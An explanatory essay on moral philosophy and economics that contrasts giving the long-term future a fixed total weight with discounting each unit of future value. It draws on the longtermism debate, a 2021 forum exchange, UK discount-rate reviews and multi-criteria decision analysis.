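# Fixed total weight for the long-term future, and how it differs from weighting each unit of future value

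## What does it mean to give the long-term future a fixed weight?

An agent who gives the long-term future a fixed total weight assigns all of it a set share of their scale of values, for example half. That share stays the same whether the future could hold a trillion lives or a trillion trillion. Most proposals for limiting the far future's influence instead shrink the value of each future life, or of each unit of future well-being, and then add up the shrunken amounts. The factor by which they shrink each unit is a per-unit weight. The two approaches are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the future "gets 50%", but they lead to very different choices. The distinction came up in an online debate about longtermism in August 2021.

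### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent usually does not know for certain what an act will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

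The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone planning a long walk who thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

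If the three outcomes keep their order but their utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella gives an expected utility of 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their ranking. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every choice unchanged, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. On such a scale, "half the weight" has no definite meaning until the agent says which outcomes mark the bottom and the top of each half.

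### Strong longtermism and the argument from size

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks people have today. Strong longtermism is more demanding. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper lets the far future begin at some surprisingly distant date, "say, 100 years" from the decision. Here, near-term value means value realised before that date, and far-future value means value realised after it.

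*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues for the strong view in two steps: an astronomical number of people could still come to exist, and the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. At about a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call this a typical lower-end estimate. The scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill list range from 10¹⁴ lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴. They also test the argument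 with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, for readers who distrust speculation about space settlement.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares small reductions in the risk of human extinction with malaria bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, lowering extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. If 10²⁴ are to come, it saves ten quadrillion. The paper estimates that each $100 spent on pandemic preparedness adds 200 million future lives on its main estimate, 200 on its low one, and 0.02 on its most cautious one, which is slightly fewer than bednets save. On the most cautious estimate, the paper's case therefore depends on work to make artificial superintelligence safe. It puts the benefit of that work at 100 lives per $100 but concedes that no hard quantitative evidence supports the figure.

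The argument thus depends mostly on the size of the future, and it works only under certain conditions. Bostrom (2003) names two in *Astronomical Waste*. Value must add up across people, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others also exist, and future value must not be discounted for time. He adds that either condition can be relaxed slightly without changing the conclusion. A per-unit weight below one relaxes the condition about time, whereas a fixed total weight violates the condition that value adds up, because each future person counts for less when there could be more of them.

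Philosophers also dispute strong longtermism on other grounds. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* suggests that it may hold in fewer decisions than many of its supporters suppose. That dispute is about what present actions can achieve, and an agent on either side still has to decide how much the future is worth.

### The exchange of August 2021

David Manheim posted *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* on 8 August 2021 on the discussion forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. He proposed a middle position because he disliked both of the usual options. If we do not discount future lives at all, he wrote, the future overwhelms the present, and a minuscule reduction in long-term risk could justify almost any sacrifice now. If we discount exponentially, by the same percentage every year, he argued, a candy bar today is worth more than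 everything that happens to humanity from around the year 12,000 onwards.

His alternative, which he called "regular longtermism", was to discount the future at whatever rate people today think appropriate, and separately to place significant value on the long-term future going well. He had no strong reason for any particular balance, but suggested "very tentatively" that the near term and the long term should count about equally. He did not think the exact split mattered much, since almost any non-trivial weight on the far future would call for far more effort against existential risks (those that threaten humanity's whole future) than the world makes now.

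Manheim had not said what the two weights attach to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that utilitarian reasoning was very unlikely to arrive at such a split. Later the same day, Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked whether there were two different proposals. The first was to construct a value function that gave half its weight to near-term value and half to far-future value, and do whatever scored best on it. The second was to spend half of one's energy on the best long-term project and half on the best near-term project, or to have half of the community do each. Todd thought Manheim meant the first and Yudkowsky the second, and he had a hunch that the two would lead to different results.

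Elliott Thornley supported the hunch the next day. He recalled a talk in which the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that dividing a budget evenly can fund different projects from using an evenly weighted value function. Thornley's version of the function multiplied near-term and long-term value by 0.5 each and added the results.

Manheim replied that this was why the point needed clarifying. He meant that the future as a whole gets "no more than a 50% weight" in the agent's utility function, not that each unit of future value is worth half as much.

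Much of the remaining discussion was about who believed in strong longtermism. Todd objected that, as far as he knew, no key researcher wanted to act on it to the exclusion of everything else. Ord wrote that he did not consider himself a proponent of it. MacAskill said his next book would defend the claim that influencing the long-term future is *among* the key moral priorities of our time, and that he reserved the word "strong" for the claim that it is *the* priority. Manheim edited his post and conceded that he had been arguing against a weak version of the other side, though he noted that several commenters had embraced that version. The point about weights holds for anyone who wants to limit how much the far future counts, regardless of who believes in strong longtermism.

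### What the 50% can attach to

Round numbers show how much the possible meanings differ. This example uses 10¹⁰ (ten billion) near-term lives and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ far-future lives. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the United Nations' population projections, puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and at about 10.3 billion at its peak in the mid-2080s. Adding everyone born over the next century would raise the near-term figure, but not by enough to matter here.

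If the 50% weight applies to each unit of value, every future life counts as half a present life, and the future comes to 5 × 10¹⁵ against 10¹⁰ for the near term. The future then makes up about 99.9998% of the total, compared with 99.9999% without any weight. Halving the value of every future life therefore lowers the future's share by only about one part in a million.

Suppose instead that the 50% applies to the far future as a whole. The agent scores the near term from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 1 for its best, scores the far future the same way, and adds half of one score to half of the other. If the far-future scale runs from no lives to all 10¹⁶, losing all of them lowers the total by 0.5. If the near-term scale runs from no lives to all 10¹⁰, losing all of those also lowers the total by 0.5. The far future would still have half of the weight if it could hold 10²⁴ lives.

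| Lives the far future could hold | Its share if every life counts equally | Its share if each future life counts half | Its share under a fixed total weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 99.99% | 99.98% | 50% |
| 10¹⁶ | 99.9999% | 99.9998% | 50% |
| 10²⁴ | 99.999999999999% | 99.999999999998% | 50% |

For the last column to stay constant, each future life must count for less as the possible number of future lives grows. If both scores increase linearly with the number of lives, one near-term life is worth a million future lives when the future could hold 10¹⁶, and 10¹⁴ when it could hold 10²⁴. With a per-unit weight of one half, two future lives are worth one near-term life, however large the future is.

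The 50% can also apply to resources, as in the divided effort that Todd described. An agent who follows such a rule spends half of its money or time on the far future, whatever value it places on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard argument for strong longtermism concerns the good that extra money would do at or near today's level of spending. It does not show how quickly the returns would fall if spending grew. Someone could therefore accept the argument in full, believe that nearly all value lies in the far future, and still want less than 2% of the world's output redirected towards reducing technological risks to that future.

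### A cap and a fixed weight

Manheim's two wordings differ slightly. In his post, he proposed that near-term and far-future value should count about equally, which is a fixed weight. In his reply to Thornley, he wrote "no more than" 50%, which is a cap on how much far-future value can add to utility.

A fixed weight and a cap give different results when the future is small. Suppose only 100 million people could live after the next hundred years. An agent with a cap might count each of them as much as someone alive today, and stop counting only once the far future had added as much as the ten billion near-term lives. The 100 million lives fall below that cap, so the far future makes up about 1% of the total. An agent with a fixed weight of 50% gives those lives half of the total weight, so each counts a hundred times as much as a near-term life. That looks odd, and people drawn to a fixed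 weight only because very large futures worry them may prefer a cap.

From here on, "fixed total weight" means the long-term future's set share (50% in the examples), and "cap" means only an upper limit. A fixed total weight implies a cap, because the far future can never add more than its share, but a cap can exist without a fixed total weight.

Can an agent have a utility function of this kind at all? Yes. Write N for the near-term score and F for the far-future score, each between 0 and 1, and the function is

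U = ½N + ½F.

The function gives every outcome a number, which is all a utility function has to do, so the agent can use it to calculate expected utilities, as the walker did with the umbrella. The difficulties lie in what the function implies. The first is that the agent cannot calculate F until it has decided what the best and worst possible far futures are.

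## What happens when each unit of future value is weighted?

An agent who weights each unit of future value does not have to decide what the best and worst possible futures are. It needs only a schedule with one weight, d(t), for each year t. It multiplies the value realised in each year, v(t), by that year's weight and adds up the results:

V = d(0)v(0) + d(1)v(1) + d(2)v(2) + …

The present year has a weight of 1. If d(50) is 0.6, saving a life in fifty years is worth 0.6 times as much as saving one today, so the agent would forgo saving six lives now to save more than ten then. This exchange rate depends only on the date. It stays the same whether ten billion other people or none are alive in fifty years, and even if the agent learns that the future is a trillion times larger than it had thought.

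A schedule therefore settles many choices by itself. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, considers successive policy makers who disagree about what is good but apply the same schedule. Suppose they can make the same improvement either in years 10 to 20 or in years 30 to 50. If the weights fall by 2% a year, the earlier period counts as 7.4 years of the improvement at full weight, and the later period counts as 9.0. Everyone who regards the change as an improvement should choose the later period, however large they think the improvement is.

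### Flat, exponential and slowly declining weights

The simplest schedule gives every year after the first century the same reduced weight. As the earlier example with 10¹⁰ near-term and 10¹⁶ far-future lives showed, halving the value of far-future lives hardly changes their share of the total. A factor of one millionth would make the near term and the far future equal in that example, but the result depends on how many lives the far future could hold. With 10¹⁴ lives, the same factor would leave the far future with about 1% of the total, and with 10²⁴ lives, 99.999999%.

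Exponential discounting gives value in year t a weight of d(t) = e^(−rt), where r is the yearly discount rate. If value per year is constant and continues forever, the weights add up to 1/r. Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, use this total to measure how heavily a schedule discounts. At 2% a year the total is 50, so an endless future counts as much as 50 years at full weight. The years after year T contribute e^(−rT)/r, which is a share of e^(−rT) of the total. At 1% a year, everything after the first 100 years gets 37% of the total weight, and everything after the first 1,000 years gets 0.0045%.

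Weighting each unit of future value does not fix the far future's share of the total, because that share also depends on how much value each year contains. If value per year is constant, an agent can give the far future half of the total by setting r at 0.69%. But if value per year rises a thousandfold in year 100 and stays there, the same weights give the far future 99.9%. Even in the constant case, nearly all of the far future's half comes from the next few centuries, and everything after year 1,000 gets about 0.1% of the total.

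Other schedules fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Early versions of hyperbolic discounting used weights such as 1/(1 + t), which approach zero so slowly that their sum is infinite. The weights up to year T add up to roughly the natural logarithm of 1 + T, which grows without limit. Whatever date the agent picks, almost all of the weight lies beyond it. Jamison and Jamison point out that any improvement up to that date, however large, therefore counts for less than a tiny loss repeated every year afterwards for ever.

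Suppose a gain of ten units a year for the first century is followed by a loss of one unit a year. Under these weights, the loss must last about 10²² years to outweigh the gain. If the future ends after a billion years, the first century still has 22% of the total weight. The infinite sum is therefore a serious problem for a theory that allows endless futures, but a much smaller one for an agent who is sure that the future is finite.

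Jamison and Jamison favour an intermediate schedule for judging public projects, with weights of 1/(1 + rt)². These weights have the same finite total as exponential weights, 1/r, but spread it over a far longer period. The table assumes constant value per year for ever.

| Weight on year t | Total weight, in years at full weight | Share after year 100 | Share after year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
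| e^(−0.001t) | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| e^(−0.01t) | 100 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| e^(−0.02t) | 50 | 14% | 0.0000002% |
| 1/(1 + 0.01t)² | 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/(1 + t) | infinite | nearly all | nearly all |

### When per-unit weights also limit the total

Whether a schedule of weights limits the far future's total depends on how value per year changes. If civilisation spreads through space, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. Exponential weights eventually fall faster than any power of time rises. For example, if value per year grows as t² and the discount rate is r, the discounted total is 2/r³, which is large when r is small but still finite.

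*Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example of this kind. Settlers spread at light speed from the centre of the Milky Way, which is treated as a flat disc, and weights halve every ten years, roughly in line with returns on investment. The post gives 3.3% as the share of total value that comes after the first ten years, but on its own formula 3.3% is the share from the first ten years. Its conclusion that the distant future hardly matters to such an agent still holds, since only about 3% of the value comes after year 100 and about two parts in 10²⁷ after year 1,000.

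The result depends a good deal on the high discount rate, about 7% a year. If the rate were 1% and growth were still quadratic, 92% of the total would come after year 100, though only 0.3% would come after year 1,000. So even when the total is finite, most of it can come from the far future, if that means anything more than a century away.

If value per year grows exponentially at a rate g and is discounted at a rate r, the weighted value of year t is proportional to e^((g−r)t). With a discount rate of 1% and growth of 0.5%, the weighted values shrink by 0.5% a year and the total is finite. With growth of 2%, each year contributes more than the one before, year 1,000 contributes about 22,000 times as much as the present year, and the total has no limit. The total also has no limit when the two rates are equal, because every year contributes the same amount. Similarly, Chichilnisky, Hammond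 and Stern (2018) point out in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that discounting each generation's total welfare gives a finite sum only if population grows slowly enough.

Exponential growth probably cannot last forever. The LessWrong post argues that a given region of space can support only so much value, so growth can ultimately come only from expansion at a limited speed, unless physics has some loophole. But growth could still exceed a low discount rate for several centuries, long enough to matter to an agent whose far future begins in 100 years.

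Exponential weights can give every possible future a finite total without limiting how large that total can be. If every year of one possible future holds a million times as much value as the same year of another, its discounted total is also a million times larger. The weights set an upper limit across all possible futures only if the agent knows the most value that any year could contain. If that maximum is M and the discount rate is r, the total cannot exceed M/r.

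### Three reasons to discount

The weights considered so far apply to value itself, such as lives or well-being. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for preferring earlier well-being to later well-being only because it comes earlier. Chichilnisky and colleagues explain it by comparing two lives that differ only in when they start. At a rate of 2% a year, a life that starts in 35 years is worth half as much as one that starts today.

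Most discount rates in public policy apply to money or goods, and they include a second reason for discounting. People in the future may be richer, and an extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The usual formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

discount rate for money = ρ + θg.

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is now the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ is the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If θ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from an extra pound. An agent who gives every life equal weight can set ρ to zero and still discount money heavily. The agent's discount rate could even be negative. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that if climate change made future people much poorer, extra goods would be worth more to them than to us.

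According to Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance discounted most benefits at 3.5% a year but health at 1.5%. The Treasury left the growth term of two percentage points out of the health rate because it did not consider income growth relevant to the value of health.

The third reason is that future people may never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century and a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Weighting each generation by its chance of existing gives the same weights as exponential discounting at 0.1% a year. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this extinction discounting and defend it as fair to all generations, because everyone who does live counts equally.

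A discount for extinction risk reflects the probability that future value will exist, so it shouldn't be treated as a per-unit weight on that value. An agent that calculates expected utility has already multiplied each outcome by its probability, and discounting again for extinction would count the same risk twice. The agent's actions can also change these probabilities. Reducing the yearly risk of extinction lowers the discount rate, whereas pure time preference stays the same however safe the world becomes.

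### The dispute over pure time preference

Most moral philosophers who have written on pure time preference reject it. Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, cites two non-utilitarians who also reject pure time preference, John Rawls and Simon Caney. Caney argues that a person's place in time does not make them more or less deserving, or their needs more or less pressing, so it cannot affect their moral status.

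Mogensen thinks this argument proves too little. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he does not believe other people have lower moral status. Such partiality comes from relationships. We may give special weight to our children, somewhat less to our grandchildren, and less again to each later generation, so something like a discount rate could follow from weakening ties of kinship.

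One of Derek Parfit's two objections to this idea was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harms, so a discount based on them could not apply to every kind of effect. Mogensen replies that relationships do seem to matter to the ethics of harm. He adds that large policies change which people are born. On some accounts, people who owe their existence to a policy cannot be harmed by it, because without it they would never have lived.

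Parfit also objected that a discount based on kinship would have to become less steep with time. Mogensen rejects this objection too, but it is hard to reject over long periods. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today is worth about 22,000 lives in a thousand years and 485 million in two thousand. A remote descendant may be no closer to us than a living stranger, yet hardly anyone thinks their own child's life is worth those of 22,000 strangers. Kinship might justify weights that fall for a few generations and then level off. A vast future would still dominate under such weights, for the same reason that it does under a flat factor.

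A defender of discounting could avoid the extreme exchange rates by using weights that decline more slowly. Under weights of 1/(1 + 0.01t)², where t is in years, one life today is worth 441 lives in two thousand years. However, discount rates that fall over time can lead an agent to abandon plans it once thought best. Chichilnisky also objects that discounting lets present generations dictate to future ones, and this objection led her to a different kind of rule.

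Kenneth Arrow gave a different argument for pure time preference, which he took from Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose the world lasts for ever, only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit in every later year. If all years count equally, the benefit of each unit is infinite, so however much the first generation has already given up, short of its entire income, it should give up more. Koopmans had proved more generally that a continuous ranking of endless streams of benefits must show impatience in at least some cases if it always counts an improvement in any period as an improvement overall.

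Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that we need not treat the world as endless. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and no life can be infinitely good or bad, then expected total welfare is finite. The agent can then compare options without favouring anyone for being born early. Chichilnisky and colleagues also doubt that Koopmans meant his result to apply to justice between generations, because he set out to describe the impatience of a single consumer.

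That answer removes the contradiction but leaves Arrow's other worry, that equal weights require too much sacrifice from people alive now. For example, suppose the first generation can invest for only one year, each unit it gives up adds 0.02 units a year for ever, and θ is 1. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and no pure time preference, each unit sacrificed yields 20 units in expectation, so the first generation should keep giving until its consumption that year is a twentieth of what later people enjoy. If extinction risk and pure time preference together reduce the weights by 1% a year, each unit sacrificed yields a weighted total of two units, and the first generation should stop when its consumption is half of theirs.

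Arrow found the larger sacrifices unacceptable. One reply is that the θg term already reduces the sacrifice required when the economy grows, since we have less reason to save for people who will be richer than we are. Another is that the worry is about how much one generation may ask of itself, which an agent could limit directly without holding that a death in the year 3000 matters less than a death today. Arrow thought the choice of ρ made little difference to climate policy, since the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong either way.

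### What governments and experts use

Economists use low rates of pure time preference. In the climate policy debate that followed the British government's Stern Review of 2006, the economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, only to account for the risk of extinction. If each year has the same value before discounting, everything after the first century has 22% of the total weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's.

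Britain's recent review of its discount rate divides the old 3.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth, and 1% for a mixture of catastrophe and other risks. HM Treasury lowered the rate to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, and since 2018 it has limited appraisals to 125 years.

Freeman and Groom, the economists the Treasury asked to review these figures, reported in June 2026. They kept pure time preference at 0.5%, reduced expected growth to 1.5% a year, and raised θ to 1.25. Subtracting half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey. They also kept the extra 1% for all standard projects, making 3% in total, but now as a premium for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. Projects that are most beneficial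 in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness, could get a rate of 1.5% instead if the Treasury agreed.

The University of York (2026) announced on 5 November that the government had cut the headline rate to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Some countries let their rate decline with time, but Webb cites 2023 guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget that set a constant 2%.

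Experts still disagree about the rate of pure time preference. CETEx (2026), a research centre, recommended a rate of zero in its February advice to the review. Freeman and Groom regard both zero and 0.5% as plausible. Their survey respondents agreed more on other matters. They strongly favoured rates that decline over time, and many expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

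Pure time preference accounts for only a small part of the discounting in these official rates. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommend, £1 million of benefits in 125 years counts as about £45,000 today. With pure time preference of 0.5% alone, it would count as about £536,000. They recommend no rate beyond 125 years because small errors compound over such periods. Instead, they ask the government to analyse the effects on welfare directly.

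## How can a utility function hold the total weight fixed?

Yearly weights limit what the far future can add up to only if something else limits how much value each year can hold. An agent who wants to fix the far future's total has to put the limit into the utility function itself. A general form of such a function is

U = w_N × (n/N) + w_F × g(f).

Here n is the amount of near-term value and f the amount of far-future value, both counted in lives for simplicity. N is now the near-term range, the difference in lives between the worst and best near-term outcomes on the agent's scale, rather than the whole near-term score it stood for in the first section's formula. The function g turns far-future value into a score from 0 for the worst far future to 1 for the best. The weights w_N and w_F add up to 1, so an agent who splits them evenly sets each at ½. Since g stays between 0 and 1, the far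 future cannot change U by more than w_F.

### What the percentage compares

Utility has no natural unit, so the two weights can only set how much the full range of one scale is worth relative to the full range of the other. At 50/50, moving the far future from its worst outcome to its best is worth exactly as much as N near-term lives.

If N is eight billion lives, roughly today's population, the whole far future is worth eight billion near-term lives. Another agent, thinking of a health programme that could save at most a million people, might set N at one million. With the same 50/50 weights, this agent values the whole far future at one million near-term lives, 8,000 times less. Both agents would say they give the future half the weight.

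The bottom of the scale also affects how much a loss lowers U. In the examples so far, the far-future scale runs from no lives to 10¹⁶ good ones, but a future full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, human extinction sits halfway up the scale. Losing all 10¹⁶ good lives then lowers U by 0.25 instead of 0.5, although w_F is still 50%.

Decision analysts know this problem well, because they help organisations choose between options that are good in different ways. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) describe the most common model in their field, which has the same form as U and gives each objective a weighted score. Analysts who use importance weights ask how much more one objective matters than another. Parnell and Trainor object that this question is incomplete and that importance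 weights have no mathematical definition. They recommend swing weights, which compare the gain from raising one objective from its worst level to its best with the gain from doing the same for another. In a version of the question they quote from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives, the decision-maker imagines every objective at its worst level and says which ones they would rather raise to their best.

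The UK government's 2024 guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important to the buyers, but it should get a low weight in that choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how a buyer can choose the wrong car by weighting price without considering the range of prices. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the buyer gives price 70% of the weight. If the cheapest car gets full marks for price and the most expensive gets none, the cheapest wins with 7 points out of 10. The most expensive gets 3, although it is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. After Monat corrects all the weights for range, price gets about 18% of the weight and the most expensive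 car wins by 8.2 points to 1.8.

When value rises in a straight line and a range shrinks from R to r, the analyst should multiply that range's weight by r/R and then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. To value the future exactly as the first agent does, the agent with N at one million would therefore have to give the near term 0.0125% of the weight and the far future 99.9875%.

People do not adjust their importance weights well when the range of options changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, ran two experiments in which subjects were unwilling to change their weights when the set of options changed. The researchers concluded that people already have plausible ranges in mind when they judge importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*,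 found that people do adjust, but by less than the theory requires. On their index, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, Monat reports an average of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct judgements of importance did not respond to the range at all, and that swing weights responded too little.

Saying that the near term and the far future should count "about equally" assigns them importance weights, as Manheim's proposal does. Parnell and Trainor would ask him to state his ranges. Monat instead thinks people judge importance on a "global scale" from the worst to the best they can imagine, and that analysts should score the options on that scale rather than ask for different weights. On this reading, Manheim's 50% covers everything that could go right or wrong in each period.

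That may be too generous when it comes to the far future. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. In five of them, people ignored the range. The range had a substantial effect in the sixth, where the scales measured leadership and interpersonal skills in an artificial way that the subjects could not relate to anything they knew. Few people have a settled sense of what 10¹⁶ lives are worth compared with 10²⁴, so their 50% could easily depend on which number they heard last.

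### When the two kinds of weight are the same function

Suppose the agent knows the size of the best possible future, F lives, and the score rises in a straight line from 0 for no lives to 1 for F. Then g(f) is f/F, and

U = w_N × (n/N) + w_F × (f/F).

Multiplying this by N/w_N changes none of the agent's choices and gives

n + (w_F/w_N) × (N/F) × f.

This is the number of near-term lives plus the number of far-future lives, with each far-future life multiplied by a constant per-unit weight of (w_F/w_N) × (N/F). With a 50/50 split and N at 10¹⁰, that weight is 10⁻⁶ if F is 10¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴ if F is 10²⁴, which matches the exchange rates in the first section.

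The conversion also works in the other direction. With the same N and with F at 10¹⁶, a per-unit weight of one half gives the same function as a fixed total weight of 99.9998% on the far future. So if F is known and constant and g is a straight line, the two kinds of weight describe the same preferences, and an observer could not tell from an agent's choices which kind the agent had in mind. Manheim's distinction is then only a difference in the size of the weight.

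The two approaches differ when F is uncertain or changes, when the agent compares cases with different values of F, or when g is curved. For example, if an astronomical discovery raises F from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴, an agent with a per-unit weight of 10⁻⁶ keeps that weight, while an agent who holds the total at 50% has to value each future life a hundred million times less than before.

If g is curved, one more future life is worth (w_F/w_N) × N × g′(f) near-term lives, where g′(f) is the slope of g at f. This slope changes with f, so no single per-unit weight can reproduce the agent's choices. But any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so a constant weight is still a good approximation when the agent knows roughly how large the future will be and can change it only slightly.

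The formula does not specify how the agent chooses g or what happens to g when beliefs about F change. There are at least three ways to construct g, all compatible with Manheim's proposal.

### Scoring the share of potential

A share-of-potential function scores the far future by f/F, where f is the value achieved and F is the most that anyone could have achieved. A future with 10¹⁵ good lives scores 0.1 in a universe with room for 10¹⁶, and one billionth in a universe with room for 10²⁴. A full description of an outcome must therefore include how much was possible as well as what happened. With such descriptions, the same function applies in every case, and new evidence about F changes only the agent's probabilities.

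The drawback is that two histories can contain the same people leading the same lives, yet one scores a hundred million times lower because it had more unused room. A total utilitarian, who adds up welfare, would value the two equally. Someone who thinks it is worse to waste a large opportunity than a small one might accept the result, although a penalty of that size needs a good argument.

A share also requires a finite F. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim 2021), which came out seven months before Manheim's forum post, argues that F is finite. It starts from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which means that even at the speed of light we could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. The time available is finite too, because matter eventually decays, black holes evaporate, and nothing done today can affect what remains. A finite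 region can store only a finite amount of information, which the paper puts at 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. Valuing one outcome above another requires a brain or other physical system to represent the comparison, so the amount of value that can figure in a decision is also limited.

One objection is that some goods might be infinitely better than others, so that no number of bananas could make up for a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite values can represent even this preference if the supply of each good is finite. If the universe can hold at most M of each of three goods, the agent can give the lowest a value of 1, the middle one M + 1, and the highest a value greater than that of all the others combined. Their value for the highest, M² + 1, is slightly too small, since M of each lower good would add up to M² + 2M, but their argument works with (M + 1)² instead.

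Sandberg and Manheim concede that physics might be wrong, and that any chance of infinite value makes the expected total infinite. This is a serious problem for an agent that adds up value, but the effect on a share-of-potential function is different. They observe that any finite achievement is exactly zero as a fraction of infinity. An agent with this function that can produce only finite value in such a universe would find all its options there equally worthless for the far future. If it could produce infinite value, the share would be undefined.

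Even if the future is finite, its possible size is very uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ future lives, and Bostrom has suggested that an interstellar civilisation of digital minds could support 10⁵² lives of a century each. With N at 10¹⁰ and a 50/50 split, these figures give per-unit weights from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁴². The limit on information does not narrow this range. The number of states that 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits can represent has about 2.5 × 10¹²¹ digits, and an agent who used that number as F would score every realistic future at practically zero.

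Even an agent who knew F would have to decide whether F should represent the best possible future or the best one that is at all likely. Sandberg and Manheim quote MacAskill as expecting the future to achieve close to zero relative to the best possible one, because the best is probably a very narrow target. Suppose a good but unremarkable future scores 0.01. If the weight is split 50/50 between the near term and the far future, and N is 10¹⁰, avoiding extinction in favour of that future is worth 100 million near-term lives, and nearly all of the far future's half of the weight goes to the difference between a good future and a perfect one.

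### Using a bounded function

A bounded function does not need F at all. The agent picks a constant c and scores the far future by, for example,

g(f) = 1 − e^(−f/c).

The score rises with every extra life but never reaches 1. At c lives it is 0.63, and at ten times c it is 0.99995.

| Far-future lives | Score if c = 10¹⁰ | Score if c = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.63 | 0.000001 |
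| 10¹⁴ | almost 1 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁶ | almost 1 | 0.63 |
| 10²⁴ | almost 1 | almost 1 |

This is a cap in the sense of the first section. The far future gets close to its full weight only if it could hold many more than c lives. If c and N are both 10¹⁰ and the split is 50/50, the first future life counts as much as a near-term one, and a future of 100 million people counts as much as about 99.5 million near-term lives. An agent who worries only about enormous futures may find this attractive.

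But the curve then flattens very quickly. If the future would otherwise hold 10¹⁴ lives and a disaster destroys 99% of them, 10¹² lives remain and the score falls by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agent would not give up a single near-term life to prevent the disaster. Choosing c = 10¹⁶ makes the agent care about the loss, but each of the first future lives is then worth only a millionth of a near-term life.

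A curve that flattens more slowly partly avoids this problem. If the curve is f/(f + c) with c = 10¹⁰, preventing the same disaster is worth about 98 million near-term lives. An agent therefore has to justify the curve's shape as well as its upper limit. The shape also determines which gambles the agent will take with the future.

The exponential curve also has no lower limit, which is a problem if the far future could be worse than nothing. A future with a value of −10c scores about −22,000, so the threat of bad futures can overwhelm the near term, just as good futures do for an agent who simply adds up value. Replacing the curve with f/(c + |f|) sets a limit in both directions, because that function runs from −1 to 1. The result can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

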